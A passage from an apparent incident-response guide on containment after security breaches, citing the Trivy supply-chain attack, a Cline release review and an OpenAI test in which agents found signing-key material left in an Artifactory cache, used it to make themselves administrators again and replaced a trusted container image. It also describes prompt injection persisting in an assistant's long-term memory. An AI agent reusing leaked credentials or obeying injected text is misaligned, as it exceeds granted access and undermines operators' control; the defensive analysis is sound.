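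Intruders can regain revoked access if responders miss credentials left in a cache. At OpenAI, earlier agents had left material for a signing key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read. Agents in a later test found it on 19 July and used it to make themselves administrators again. Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in the same server's cache with their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the replacement.

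Deleting a poisoned image may also leave other malware behind. When developers ran the malicious Trivy program on their own machines, it installed a second program that regularly checked for new instructions. Similarly, if an application hit by prompt injection has stored the attacker's text in its long-term memory, deleting the original ticket would leave that copy in place, and the application could follow the attacker's instructions again in the next conversation.

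Searching for one known address isn't enough to find out what ran. If the Trivy malware couldn't reach the attacker's server, it tried to publish the stolen data in a new repository in the victim's GitHub account. Aqua therefore told users to look for a repository with a particular name as well as check their network logs. To find out what the attacker might have published, Cline reviewed every release on four distribution channels over about two months and found only the one unauthorised version.

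Notifying victims can also help investigators. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because an intruder had used them in an incident there. OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were the intruders. But a warning works only if somebody acts on it, and nobody at Cline acted on Khan's private report.

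### When containment does the damage

Automatic containment can stop a real service by mistake. If a rule wrongly isolates one in 10,000 containers, Example would lose a healthy container every day. Example could tolerate this if ten other containers were doing the same job, but not if the rule shut down every container with the same image.

People can overreact too, sometimes for good reasons. After the Trivy attack, the Apache Software Foundation disabled a class of previously approved build actions, although only a small number of its projects used Trivy's, according to its *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident*. The decision was cautious, and delayed builds are usually easier to recover from than stolen publishing credentials. A hospital or payment service couldn't accept the same interruption so easily.

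An attacker may also trigger containment on purpose. If Example turned off its assistant whenever a ticket contained a suspected injection, anyone could take the assistant offline by submitting such a ticket. An intruder who controlled one container could make it contact forbidden addresses until the system isolated the whole service. The intruder could also use false alarms to keep staff busy while stealing data elsewhere.

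Example can reduce these risks by keeping each automatic action narrow. When a ticket looks suspicious, the system should end that one session and send the ticket to an employee, without interrupting other customers. If the system has already isolated three containers of a service within an hour, it could page someone before isolating a fourth, while still blocking unknown outgoing connections from all of them. The attacker might keep a foothold for a few more minutes, but would find it harder to send anything out.

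As with its admission rule, Example should first run automatic containment in report-only mode for a few weeks. It should then rehearse a real shutdown, including revoking shared passwords, to learn which programs fail when a password changes and whether the person on call overnight has permission to change it.
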